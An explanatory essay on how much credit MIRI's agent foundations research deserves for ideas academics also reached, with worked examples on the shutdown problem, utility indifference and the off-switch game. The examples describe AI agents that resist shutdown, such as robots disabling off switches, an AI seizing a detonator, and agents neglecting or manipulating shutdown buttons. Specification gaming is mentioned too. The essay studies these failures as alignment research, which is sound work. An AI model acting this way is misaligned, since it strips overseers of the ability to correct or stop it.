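# How much credit agent foundations research deserves for ideas that academics also reached

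## What was the agent foundations program, and which of its ideas have close relatives?

Agent foundations is a program of mathematical research on what it means for a system to reason, choose and pursue goals reliably. An agent here is anything that takes in information and picks actions to achieve some goal, such as a person, a chess program or a robot. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, made the program its main work in 2013 because its staff expected machines to overtake human intelligence and thought nobody yet knew how to make such machines safe. Over roughly the next five years, researchers at or near MIRI published ideas about machines that accept correction, about optimizing only to a limited degree, about how measures fail when someone optimizes them, and about uncertainty in mathematics. Each of these ideas has a close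 relative in academic work, one of which appeared two years later and another half a century earlier. How much credit MIRI deserves depends on how its ideas and their relatives are connected, and on what would have happened if MIRI had never worked on these problems.

### MIRI and its program

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to a 2024 MIRI strategy update, the founders wanted smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to the alignment problem, which is how to get such a system to pursue what people actually want. For some years it mostly wrote for the public and built communities around the subject. In 2013 it took its present name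 and moved to full-time technical research.

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who joined MIRI in December 2015, divides the work into three eras by the person at its center: Yudkowsky from 2001 to 2013, Benya Fallenstein from 2014 to 2016, and himself from 2017. The staff changed almost completely between eras, but Garrabrant sees a single subject in all three. He attributes this to agency being a topic that different people converge on.

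*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives the fullest statement of what the program's researchers wanted to understand, and explains it by analogy with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, since no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which was to lay out the tree of all possible moves and replies and work backwards from the endings. Nobody can build the full tree, but it is hard to explain what a practical chess program approximates, or why anyone should trust its shortcuts, without the concept of one. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to find the counterpart of Shannon's tree for general intelligence before anyone built the practical system.

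Their agenda has six topics. Four concern reliable reasoning: how an agent can model a world that contains the agent itself, how to define what would have happened if a deterministic program had acted differently, how an agent should reason about mathematical facts it hasn't had time to work out, and how it can trust a successor smarter than itself. The other two are how to make an agent tolerate its designers' errors and how to specify its goals.

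Soares and Fallenstein also chose problems partly by how few other people were working on them. They left out program verification, the mathematical checking of software, because it already had a lively research community, although they thought it crucial. They preferred "uncrowded" problems that ordinary AI research might not solve. In effect, they were predicting what would happen without their work, and if they were right, MIRI had a better than usual chance of making a difference. They acknowledged earlier work in the same document, tracing the study of probabilities for logical sentences back to Jerzy Łoś in 1955 and Haim Gaifman in 1964.

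Very few people did the work. At the start of 2015 the research team consisted of Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and Nate Soares. MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) reports that four researchers joined that year (Patrick LaVictoire, Jessica Taylor, Andrew Critch and Garrabrant) while Soares left research to run the institute, which left six. In the summer of 2016, MIRI assigned half the team to a second agenda, on machine learning (MIRI 2016). Garrabrant later estimated that agent foundations averaged about four researchers over a decade, counting those whose work was visible to outsiders. Beyond this team, MIRI paid associates at other institutions, hosted six workshops in the summer of 2015, sponsored 36 events under the name MIRIx, and took on two academics, Stuart Russell and Bart Selman, as research advisors.

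Most of the results did not appear in journals. A typical paper began as a technical report on MIRI's website or on the preprint server arXiv, and then went to a workshop attached to a large AI conference. Some work reached established venues. Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, for instance, published on self-reference at a conference on theorem proving. A good deal stayed on forums. MIRI opened one for this research in 2015, and its researchers and collaborators wrote 139 posts there that year. MIRI lists only "formally unpublished" results for several lines of work from the same year. An academic could easily miss work released in these ways, which matters when judging whether a later paper drew on it. The formal date of a paper can also be months or more later than the idea.

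MIRI focused mainly on engineering-heavy research from 2017 to 2020, and the agent foundations team left the institute at the end of June 2024. MIRI (2024) explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, no longer expected such work to produce significant results in the time available. According to MIRI's *Research* page, alignment research of any kind is now a "fairly small part" of what it does.

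### Utility, maximizers, policies and proxies

Both MIRI and the academics state their ideas in a shared vocabulary, most of which is much older than MIRI.

A *utility function* gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. For example, a robot whose job is to fetch coffee might have utility 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it does not. The scale is arbitrary, so doubling both numbers or adding seven to each would not change the robot's choices.

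An *expected utility maximizer* is an agent that takes the action with the highest average utility, with each outcome weighted by its probability. In symbols, it chooses the action *a* that maximizes the sum of *p*(*o*; *a*) × *U*(*o*) over all outcomes *o*, where *p*(*o*; *a*) is the probability that *o* follows from *a* and *U*(*o*) is the utility of *o*. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave this model its classical form in 1944, and economists and AI researchers use it constantly.

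Suppose the coffee robot has a 90% chance of success if nobody interferes, and there is a 5% chance that somebody switches it off on the way. If it leaves the off switch alone, its expected utility is 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855. If it disables the switch first, and doing so doesn't itself reduce utility, its expected utility is 0.9. A robot that maximizes expected utility will therefore disable the switch. Its utility function has no term for survival; it needs to stay on only to deliver the coffee. The example is Russell's, and *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats it: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

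A *policy* is a rule that specifies what an agent does in each situation, or the probability of each action it could take. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) uses a neural network trained on melodies. The network's policy gives the probability of every possible next note after any run of notes, perhaps 60% for G, 30% for A and 10% for all the others combined. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also describe a human's policy, as a function from the value of a robot's plan to the probability that the human lets the plan go ahead. For a perfectly rational human, that probability is 1 if the plan does no harm on balance and 0 if it does.

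A *proxy* is a measurable objective that stands in for what the designer wants. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a maximizer whose task is to win money on the stock market. Its operators also want the market to keep working, but the utility function leaves that out. If the most profitable strategy causes a crash, the maximizer has no reason to avoid it. Jaques and colleagues used a proxy for a more modest task. No known formula captures whether a tune is pleasing, so they scored melodies by rules of music theory, and they warned that hand-written rewards often cannot be fully trusted. Several of them worked at Google Brain, and they did not need MIRI's picture of superintelligent machines to reach that concern.

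### The four pairs

Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to let its operators correct it or shut it down, without resisting or manipulating the process. The paper *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) set out the problem. Three of its four authors were at MIRI, and the fourth, Stuart Armstrong, was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The academic relative is the off-switch game, in which a robot unsure of human preferences chooses whether to leave its off switch working. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell, all at Berkeley, published it in November 2016. The MIRI formulation is still in use. Nayebi (2026), at Carnegie Mellon University, starts from a paraphrase of its requirements.

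Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* is an agent that picks an action at random from the best-scoring fraction *q* of a *base distribution*, instead of taking the top action. The base distribution is a trusted distribution over actions, such as those a human might take. MIRI announced the paper on 29 November 2015. The quantilizer's relative is the *KL penalty*, which lowers a trained policy's score for moving away from a reference policy, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Jaques and colleagues used one in November 2016 to keep a network close to what it had first learned from data. They place their method in a branch of control theory for which they cite Todorov (2007), Kappen and colleagues (2012), and Rawlik and colleagues (2012).

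*Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimizes for the measure. In December 2017, Garrabrant posted a taxonomy of the ways this happens, and he and David Manheim developed it into a paper in March 2018. Its close relatives are collections of examples of *specification gaming*, which is behavior that scores well on the stated objective while defeating its purpose. Joel Lehman and colleagues gathered cases from simulated evolution in March 2018, and Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind published a running list that April.

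*Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about statements that logic already makes true or false but that nobody has worked out, such as the value of a digit of pi that no one has computed. In September 2016 Garrabrant and four colleagues introduced the *logical inductor*, a process that assigns probabilities to such statements in a way that no efficient betting strategy can exploit without limit. In its review of that year, MIRI called it possibly its most significant technical result to date. Logicians had long studied the related question of how to assign probabilities to logical sentences, from Łoś and Gaifman through to a 2013 paper by Marcus Hutter and colleagues.

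| Idea from MIRI and its circle | First public version | Academic relative | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility: Soares and colleagues | October 2014 | Off-switch game: Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | November 2016 |
| Quantilizers: Taylor | November 2015 | KL penalty: Todorov; Kappen and Rawlik; Jaques and colleagues | 2007; 2012; November 2016 |
| Taxonomy of Goodhart's law: Garrabrant; Manheim and Garrabrant | December 2017; March 2018 | Lists of specification gaming: Lehman and colleagues; Krakovna | March 2018; April 2018 |
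| Logical inductors: Garrabrant and colleagues | September 2016 | Probabilities on logical sentences: Łoś; Gaifman; Hutter and colleagues | 1955; 1964; 2013 |

The corrigibility paper is dated to a January 2015 workshop, but MIRI had released it as a report on 18 October 2014, the date of MIRI's blog post *New paper* (2014). That was 25 months before the off-switch game. Taylor's work on quantilizers came eight years after Todorov's related work and a year before Jaques's. The Goodhart taxonomy and the lists came out within about four months of each other, though many of the cases on the lists were far older. Gaifman's work preceded the logical inductor by 52 years.

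### What the question is

Publication dates show who was first, but not whether the later group learned from the earlier one or would have reached the idea alone. How much credit MIRI deserves for an idea depends on whether, without its work, someone else would have published the idea or something that serves the same purpose, and how much later. This is *counterfactual credit*, the difference a contributor made compared with what would have happened without them. When the idea would have come anyway, the credit is a *lead time*, the number of years sooner it arrived because of the contributor.

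"Without MIRI" means without the institute, its staff and the work it paid for, but not without everyone who ever collaborated with it. Armstrong had a post at Oxford and was already writing about the control of AI there, so he may well have written a paper on shutdown anyway. The question also excludes MIRI's wider influence, such as the people it drew into the field or its early writing on alignment in general.

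In 2016, Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, had four technical advisors and eight outside academics assess recent MIRI results. It judged that together the results amounted to about what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and it gave MIRI $500,000, having considered $1.5 million a year for two years. That verdict is of little use in judging counterfactual credit, since an idea's value doesn't determine whether others would soon have reached it anyway. Of the four ideas, the review covered only logical induction, then an unpublished result that MIRI asked the reviewers to keep confidential, and no outside academic assessed it. All five results in the review came from the reliable-reasoning half of the agenda, which left out corrigibility and quantilizers, and the Goodhart taxonomy did not yet exist.

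## How can one judge whether an idea would have arrived anyway?

The evidence is indirect, because nobody can rerun history without MIRI. It includes the dates of related work, who had read whom, how many people were trying to solve the problem, and how often scientists in general reach the same result independently. The kind of credit in question also matters, because people use "credit" to mean at least four things.

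### Four meanings of credit

*Priority* belongs to whoever had the idea first. *Influence through descent* is an idea's effect on later work that took its problem or solution from that idea, which citations or testimony can show. *Lead time* is how much sooner the idea came because of a particular contributor. People also give credit for *making an idea precise or usable*, for instance by turning a vague worry into a theorem, and that credit often goes to someone other than the person who had the idea.

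All four differ in the case of Gregor Mendel, who bred peas and found in 1865 that parents pass on traits in discrete units, now called genes. Mendel has priority by 35 years. Hardly anyone mentioned the work until other biologists got the same results around 1900, so it had almost no influence before then. His lead time was 35 years if an idea arrives when somebody announces it, but close to zero if it arrives when other researchers start to use it, because they started at about the time they would have had the idea anyway.

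People who studied cells deserve much of the credit for making Mendel's idea usable. The molecular geneticist Gunther Stent explains in his 1972 essay *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* that biologists in the 1860s could not connect discrete units of heredity with anything they knew about anatomy, and that Mendel's statistics were foreign to them. By 1900, biologists had discovered chromosomes and how they divide, and could match Mendel's units to something visible under a microscope.

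The physicist Henry Cavendish is a more extreme case. Many of his discoveries stayed unknown after his death, and *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts how other scientists made them again, so he changed very little despite being first. MIRI's forum posts raise a milder form of the same problem. A post could establish priority, but it didn't give the wider field a head start until somebody who needed the idea found it.

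### What a lead of two years is worth

Suppose an idea is worth 1 unit a year from the moment somebody finds it until the start of 2035, when something better replaces it. Group A finds it at the start of 2015. Group B would have found it on its own at the start of 2017. The world gets 20 units with A and would have got 18 without it, so A's *marginal credit* is 2 units. In general, marginal credit equals the idea's value per year multiplied by the lead time, which is the number of years by which A's discovery came earlier.

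The idea's 20-year life doesn't affect the answer. The discoverer of a brilliant idea deserves little marginal credit if a rival was a few months behind, and may deserve less than the discoverer of a modest idea that nobody else would have reached for decades. Credit grows if other discoveries have to wait for this one, since A then brings those forward by two years as well.

In practice nobody knows when B would have succeeded. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it would have been in 2017 and a 10% chance that no one would have found the idea before 2035. A's expected credit is then 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20, or 3.8 units. The 10% chance of a very long delay nearly doubles the credit, so relying on the most likely delay alone can be badly misleading.

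Now suppose both groups find the idea at the start of 2015. Without A, B would still deliver all 20 units, so A's marginal credit is zero, and B's is zero for the same reason. Yet if neither group had existed and nobody else had been looking, the world would have lost all 20 units.

The *Shapley value* is a standard way to divide such a total. It is calculated by adding the groups one at a time, noting how much each adds to the total, and averaging those amounts over every possible order. Whichever of A and B joins first adds 20 units, and the other adds nothing. Each group comes first in one of the two possible orders, so each averages 10 units, which is half the total.

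The same method gives B almost half the credit even when B is two years behind, which looks odd. A adds 20 units if it joins first and 2 if it joins after B, an average of 11. B adds 18 if it joins first and nothing if it joins after A, an average of 9.

| Case | Marginal credit of A | Marginal credit of B | Shapley share of A | Shapley share of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A finds the idea in 2015; B would have in 2017 | 2 | 0 | 11 | 9 |
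| Both find it in 2015 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

In the top row, B gets 9 units for a discovery it never had the chance to make. That is reasonable if the aim is to divide an idea's whole value among everyone who could have produced it, but marginal credit is the right measure of the difference A made. However, zeros in the bottom row do not mean that the idea would have arrived if neither group had worked on it.

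In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), the sociologist Robert Merton attacked the belief that when several people make the same discovery, all but one of them are superfluous. His main objection was that scientists overlook many published findings until someone publishes them again, so a second discoverer raises the chance that the idea becomes part of science. In the example, suppose each group's announcement has an even chance of attracting notice, independently of the other's. One group alone then yields 10 units on average and two yield 15, so each group's marginal credit is 5 units, even though they finished on the same day.

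### How often do two groups find the same thing?

Sociologists have long used simultaneous discoveries as evidence that an idea would have arrived anyway. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people made independently around the same time. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and does not depend on any single inventor.

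Merton (1961) went further in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*. He called discoveries that several people make independently "multiples" and those that only one person makes "singletons". He hypothesised that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", including those that look like singletons (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). On this view, a discovery that seems to be one person's work is usually one that others were also pursuing until the first person published. According to John Hedley Brooke, one of Merton's more plausible arguments is that scientists worry so much about priority, which suggests that they expect a rival to make the same discovery. This argument works best for problems that scientists already know to be popular.

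Even on this view, individuals can matter a good deal. Merton thought that a scientific genius does the work of many lesser scientists, who together would eventually have made the same discoveries. That could have taken them a long time, and the genius deserves credit for the time saved.

Merton also conceded in 1963 that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody had properly identified. Historians count the scientists who solved a problem but usually don't know how many others tried and failed, so they can't tell how many people must work on a problem before it is likely to be solved within a given period. If very few people work on it, he warned, the discovery "may become anything but inevitable". This matters for MIRI because it prefers problems that few others work on.

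A list like Ogburn and Thomas's has a simpler weakness. Its compilers looked for multiples and did not count the discoveries that only one person made, so the list shows that multiples happen but not how common they are. Matt Clancy makes this point in *How common is independent discovery?* and reviews several attempts to find the actual rate.

The best of these comes from Hill and Stein (2020), who studied structural biology from 1999 to 2017. Researchers in this field work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They normally submit each finished model to a shared database, which keeps it confidential until publication. Hill and Stein could therefore see when two teams had worked on the same or closely related proteins without relying on what either team published first. They found independent discovery for 2.9% of proteins.

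A much older survey gives a similar figure. In 1966 Hagstrom asked 1,947 academics in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology whether anyone had beaten them to a result. Clancy reports that 63% said this had happened at least once, and 1.2% said it had happened to their current project. If people were on average halfway through their projects, the risk for a whole project was around 2.5%. American patents show far less overlap. Until 2013 the patent office held a special proceeding when two applicants claimed the same invention, and it decided 1,329 of these between 1998 and 2014. Over a comparable period inventors filed about 6.3 million applications that ended in a patent, a rate of about 0.02%.

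*Idea Twins*, by Bikard at the business school INSEAD, describes a method for automatically listing recent simultaneous discoveries, which he calls idea twins. The method picks out pairs of papers that other scientists repeatedly cite together in the same parenthesis, on the theory that such papers report the same finding. According to Clancy, it found 10,927 pairs in a medical database of 29.3 million papers. The paired papers tend to have similar wording and close publication dates, and journals often printed them back to back.

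Dividing one number by the other would understate how often independent discovery happens, because a pair qualifies only if both papers have at least five citations and the full text of at least three papers citing them both is available. Bikard also explained on INSEAD Knowledge that the method depends on how scientists share credit. It finds twins that a research community has recognized as such. A logician and an AI safety researcher who reached related ideas in different vocabularies, for different readers, would probably not show up.

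Clancy uses the rates from academic papers to estimate how long it would take somebody else to publish an idea if its discoverer dropped it. If the chance of that is 2% each year, the chance that nobody has published the idea after 20 years is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. At 3% each year, it is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. On these numbers, most ordinary papers would have no replacement within two decades.

Important ideas have more people looking for them. In Hill and Stein's data, proteins with several discoverers drew an average of 26 citations over five years, against 17 for the others. More teams also pursued the proteins that looked promising beforehand. If the annual chance of rediscovery is 10%, the chance of waiting at least 20 years is 12%, and someone will probably find the idea within seven years. If the annual chance is 3%, it takes 23 years for rediscovery to become more likely than not.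 A fairly small disagreement about how many people were interested in a problem can produce a large one about lead time.

The annual chance that someone else finds an idea can also rise as related work fills in the missing steps, or fall as researchers move to other subjects. Researchers compete for an idea only if they recognize its importance in advance, and Clancy thinks the most fragile discoveries are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. In 2014 the problem of how to shut down advanced AI seemed urgent mainly to people who already expected such systems, so MIRI's version of it is closer to these fragile discoveries than to the ones researchers famously raced to make.

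Wars and closed borders come closer to a real test, because they separate scientists who would otherwise have read each other's work. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) studied the First World War, when journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and the share of citations going to the other side's papers fell by 85%. The topics in the titles of the two sides' papers moved further apart each year until the war ended. They should have stayed much the same if the ideas would have arrived at the same time without this contact.

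The Cold War lasted much longer. Borjas and Doran (2012) describe areas of mathematics that flourished in the Soviet Union and received comparatively little attention in America. They quote the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis, who had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America likely to know how to solve it. Soviet researchers had done a great deal of work on such problems. But Clancy notes that the total output of mathematics papers and the citations to them changed little after the Cold War ended. The most important results may have reached the other side earlier, or each side may have found them independently.

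### Discoveries that nobody else was close to

Stent doubted that scientists are as interchangeable as the sociologists suggested. He disputed the usual contrast between science and art, which is that if Dr. A had not discovered a fact today, Dr. B would have discovered it tomorrow, while nobody but Picasso would have painted a particular Picasso. He also defined a discovery as *premature* if nobody can connect its implications to accepted knowledge by a series of simple logical steps.

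Stent's main example is Oswald Avery's finding in 1944 that genes consist of DNA. Geneticists knew about it but could do little with it, because they believed DNA was a chain of four repeating units, too simple to carry hereditary information. When leading geneticists surveyed their field in 1950, only one of their 20 essays gave Avery's result more than a passing mention. By then Erwin Chargaff had shown that the proportions of the four units vary between species. In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase found that a virus infecting a bacterium injects most of its DNA and leaves most of its protein outside, and geneticists changed their minds within months.

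If Stent is right, Avery was eight years ahead of Hershey and Chase, but his work brought forward the use of the idea by much less. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg contested the label "premature" in *Reply to Gunther Stent on Alleged 'Prematurity' of the Work of Avery*, which *Scientific American* did not publish. The dispute is partly about influence, which is hard to see in citations alone because a paper can persuade a few people to change direction long before it persuades most of the field.

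Anyone choosing what to research has a reason to study singletons more closely than multiples. Multiples help explain the general course of science, but a scientist who wants to make a large difference should look for problems that nobody else is about to solve. Claude Shannon's 1948 information theory is often proposed as a singleton. Harry Nyquist had published related work about 20 years earlier, but it lacked Shannon's central theorems, and there is little sign that anyone came much closer in between.

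The lack of a known rival doesn't prove that an idea would not have arrived anyway. Someone who would have finished two years later had no reason to continue once the result was published, and may have left no trace. It is hard to show that only one person could have made a discovery at the time unless something kept it from other people for a long time. The clearest case would be a lost result that was still new when it resurfaced. If somebody had found a seventeenth-century proof of Fermat's last theorem in an attic in 1950, three centuries of failure by other mathematicians would have shown how far ahead its author was. Secrecy can provide similar evidence. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek hid his method of making microscope lenses in the seventeenth century, and other lensmakers took decades to match them.

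Testimony is weaker evidence. Even if everyone in a small field says they were nowhere near a result, they may be being gracious, and they don't know what their own students would have found a year later. The timing of funding can also be evidence. If a subject makes little progress for decades and starts to produce results soon after somebody funds an institute for it, the institute probably made a difference, unless the funder stepped in because results were already on the way. MIRI's position was a little like this, although its budget was small and other people were putting a lot of effort into machine learning at the same time.

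### Four tests for MIRI's ideas

None of these methods gives the date an idea would have arrived without MIRI, but they suggest four questions to ask about each pair.

One test is whether a similar academic idea existed before MIRI's. If it did, and it serves the same purpose, MIRI's lead time for that purpose is zero, whether or not MIRI's researchers knew about it. They may still deserve credit for making the idea more precise, or for producing a version that can do something the older one could not. How much credit they deserve therefore depends largely on how similar the two ideas are.

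A paper that builds on MIRI's work is no evidence that the idea would have arrived independently. In the example above, B's date of 2017 tells us A's lead time only because B was working unaided. If B had instead read A's paper in 2015 and published its own version two years later, the 2017 date would show how quickly B could follow A. Without A, B might have reached the idea in 2018, in 2040 or never. The off-switch game builds on MIRI's work on corrigibility, so the 25 months between them are not an estimate of MIRI's lead time. A paper that builds on MIRI's work does show that MIRI had influence and that somebody outside MIRI found the problem worth working on.

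Publication also makes the absence of an independent version hard to interpret. Clancy points out that the people most capable of rediscovering an idea are also the most likely to hear of it and stop looking. Lück and colleagues (2020) found a modest effect of this kind when the American patent office began to disclose applications after 18 months rather than when it granted a patent. Later applications that overlapped with pending ones fell by 5–15%. Academics who never came across MIRI's forum or technical reports are therefore especially useful to the comparison because, like the mathematicians on either side of the Iron Curtain, they show what people did without the other group's work.

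An idea is more likely to have arrived anyway if other people were already pursuing it. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson detected the faint radiation left over from the early universe in 1964 while trying to get rid of noise in a radio antenna. A group at Princeton was already preparing to search for that radiation, so it would probably have been found soon without Penzias and Wilson. This evidence is strongest when the rivals were looking for the same thing and had the means to find it. A large field with a loosely related interest is weaker evidence. Failed attempts are evidence that the idea would not have arrived soon, though they are harder to find.

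One test is how long an idea's ingredients had been available before someone combined them. Edward Lorenz came upon chaotic behavior in 1961 while running a weather simulation on a computer. Few scientists had a computer then, but many more did a decade later, so somebody else would very likely have noticed it before long. If the tools had instead been available for decades and capable people wanted the result, the missing step was probably hard to see. The 52 years between Gaifman's work and the logical inductor seem to suggest such a step, but they are an upper limit on the relevant gap. The count should start with the newest ingredient the later idea needed and include only years in which somebody had a use for the answer.

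## Are the corrigibility problem and the off-switch game the same idea?

The corrigibility problem and the off-switch game both concern a machine's incentive to resist shutdown, but they have different aims. Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong wanted a shutdown button that still works when the designers have given the machine the wrong goal. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell showed that a machine will leave its off switch alone if it is unsure what people want and expects them to use the switch sensibly. Critics of the off-switch game have mostly described cases where those conditions fail. One of the critics' main objections appeared in the corrigibility paper two years before the game was published.

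### The shutdown problem

Soares and colleagues say a corrigible agent should accept correction, not manipulate its programmers, and repair any safety measure that breaks, or at least report the fault. Any system it builds or turns itself into should remain just as open to correction.

These demands are too broad to study mathematically, so the paper concentrates on a shutdown button. The agent takes an action, observes whether anybody has pressed the button, and then takes a second action. Its programmers have written two utility functions. The normal utility, *N*, is their first attempt to state what they want, and it may be wrong. The shutdown utility, *S*, rewards shutting down safely. The task is to combine *N* and *S* into one utility function that meets five requirements:

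1. The agent shuts down if somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get somebody else to press it.
4. It has an incentive to build other agents, including its own successors, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it maximizes *N*.

The obvious approach, using *N* if nobody presses the button and *S* if somebody does, can give a robot a reason to prevent or cause a press. Suppose that delivering coffee is worth 10 to the robot, shutting down after a press is worth 1, and there is a 20% chance of a press. If the robot leaves the button alone, its expected utility is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2. If it can block the button by giving up 1 unit of utility, it gets 9, so it blocks the button. Raising the reward for shutting down to 20 creates the opposite problem, because the robot can now get 20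 by causing a press. If it can't reach the button itself, it might do something harmful so that its operators press it.

A reward of exactly 10 would remove both incentives. But the designers would need to know in advance how much utility the robot could get by carrying on, and that amount changes with events. If the robot starts out indifferent to shutdown and then wins the lottery, it gains a reason to avoid being shut down.

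### Utility indifference and why it fails

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined an AI rigged with explosives and a person ready to detonate them at the first sign of betrayal. A clever AI would take control of the detonator before doing anything else. Armstrong's solution was to have the AI work out the right reward as it goes along. He adjusted its utility function so that it expects the same utility whether or not the explosives go off. The AI then gains nothing from the effort of seizing the detonator.

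The 2015 paper does this with a compensating term, which the agent receives on top of *S* if somebody presses the button:

*f*(*a*) = E[*N* | no press; *a*] − E[*S* | press; *a*]

Here *a* is the agent's first action, and E[*N* | no press; *a*] is the normal utility it expects after taking *a* if nobody presses the button. The coffee robot's compensation is 10 − 1, or 9. A press now brings it 1 + 9 = 10, the same as delivering the coffee, so leaving the button alone is worth 10 however likely a press is. Blocking the button is worth only 9, so the robot no longer does it. The robot will also shut down when somebody presses the button, because it gets the compensation whatever it does next and shutting down still gives it more than carrying on.

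This satisfies the first requirement, and the agent will not give up any *N* to change the chance of a press. But it will not give up any *N* to keep the button working either. Suppose the agent manages a building site and is writing the cranes' control software. Making the cranes stop when somebody presses the button would take a little extra work and lower *N* by 0.1. If the agent skips it and somebody presses the button, the cranes keep swinging, an outcome that scores −1,000 on *S*.

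| | Normal utility if nobody presses | Shutdown utility if somebody presses | Compensation | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cranes obey the button | 9.9 | 1 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| Cranes ignore the button | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The agent prefers cranes that ignore the button, because the compensation rises to cover the full loss from the disaster. Soares and colleagues proved that this happens no matter how small the saving or how bad the result. The same reasoning applies when the agent rewrites its own code, so a self-improving agent could lose its shutdown behavior just because keeping it was inconvenient.

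The compensation also causes a stranger failure, because it makes the agent behave exactly like an *N*-maximizer that is certain nobody will press the button. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so just watching the coin is worth 5 on average. If it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, and *N* is then worth 10. The compensation makes a press worth 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm, as if committing to shut down after bad news could prevent the bad news.

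Attempted fixes tend to have similar problems. *Utility indifference*, on Arbital, a reference site that carried much of Yudkowsky's writing on alignment, describes an agent that treats the chance that the button will be pressed as fixed at 25%, whatever the agent does. If an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth, this agent can commit to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid hits. It then acts as though the chance of the asteroid hitting had fallen to 25%. Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor tried to find an action that is best given how likely that action makes a button press, but in a case like this one there may be no such action.

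Soares and colleagues concluded that the problem was wide open and might have no solution of this simple form. They also took *S* for granted, although safe shutdown is hard to define for a machine halfway through constructing a building. In 2024 the Oxford philosopher Elliott Thornley urged decision theorists to work on the problem. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends the original results on resistance to shutdown to agents that see only part of their surroundings and can tamper with their own rewards.

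### The off-switch game

In the off-switch game, a robot is considering a single action. Its aim is to do what is best for a human, but it does not know the action's value to her, *U*, and has only a probability for each possible value. The human knows *U*. The robot moves first and has three choices:

- It can act at once and bypass the human, for instance by disabling the off switch. The result is worth *U*.
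- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define Δ, the robot's incentive to leave the off switch working, as the expected value of waiting for the human's decision minus the expected value of acting at once or switching itself off, whichever is higher. Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20, or 4, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a rational human allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0, or 8. Δ is therefore 8 − 4, or 4, and the robot waits.

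Their Theorem 1 shows that, if the human is rational, Δ is never negative and is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Waiting beats acting by the expected harm that the human prevents, which is 0.2 × 20 = 4 in the example. It beats switching off by the expected benefit that the human allows, which is 0.8 × 10 = 8. Δ is the smaller of these two amounts, and neither can be negative. Δ is still positive, though smaller, if the robot is 99% sure that its action is good.

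Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with I. J. Good's 1967 theorem about the value of information. An agent that maximizes expected utility, and can learn something for free before it decides, never expects to do worse by learning it, because it can still make the choice it would have made anyway. In the game, the robot can learn from the human's decision whether *U* is positive or negative, so it has a reason to find out what she decides.

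Now suppose a robot is certain its action is worth +10, and the human makes the wrong decision one time in ten. Acting is worth 10, but waiting is worth 0.9 × 10, or 9, because the human will sometimes stop a good action by mistake. Δ is −1, so the robot disables the switch. A robot that is certain of *U* has nothing to learn from the human, so any chance that she will make a mistake is a reason to bypass her.

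The Berkeley researchers do not always regard this as a fault. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. They also warn against making a robot as unsure as possible just to keep it obedient, since a robot with no idea what people want can't help them. In their simulations, adding more uncertainty than the evidence justified lowered the robot's value to the human, and the loss grew with the number of actions the robot had to choose from.

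### What a press tells the robot

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their model similar in spirit to the shutdown problem, but say the two differ in why the switch gets pressed. In their game, the human presses it because the robot's action is bad for her. They argue that a press in the 2015 model is essentially a random event whose probability is unrelated to the action's value.

In the example, if something switches the waiting robot off one time in ten, regardless of whether its action is good, waiting is worth 0.9 × 4, or 3.6. That is less than the 4 it gets by acting at once, so the robot disables the switch. If instead a human looks at the action and makes the wrong decision one time in ten, waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 20, or 6.8, and the robot leaves the switch alone. When pressing the switch carries no information about whether the action is good, the best a designer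 can hope for is indifference, which is what Soares and colleagues found.

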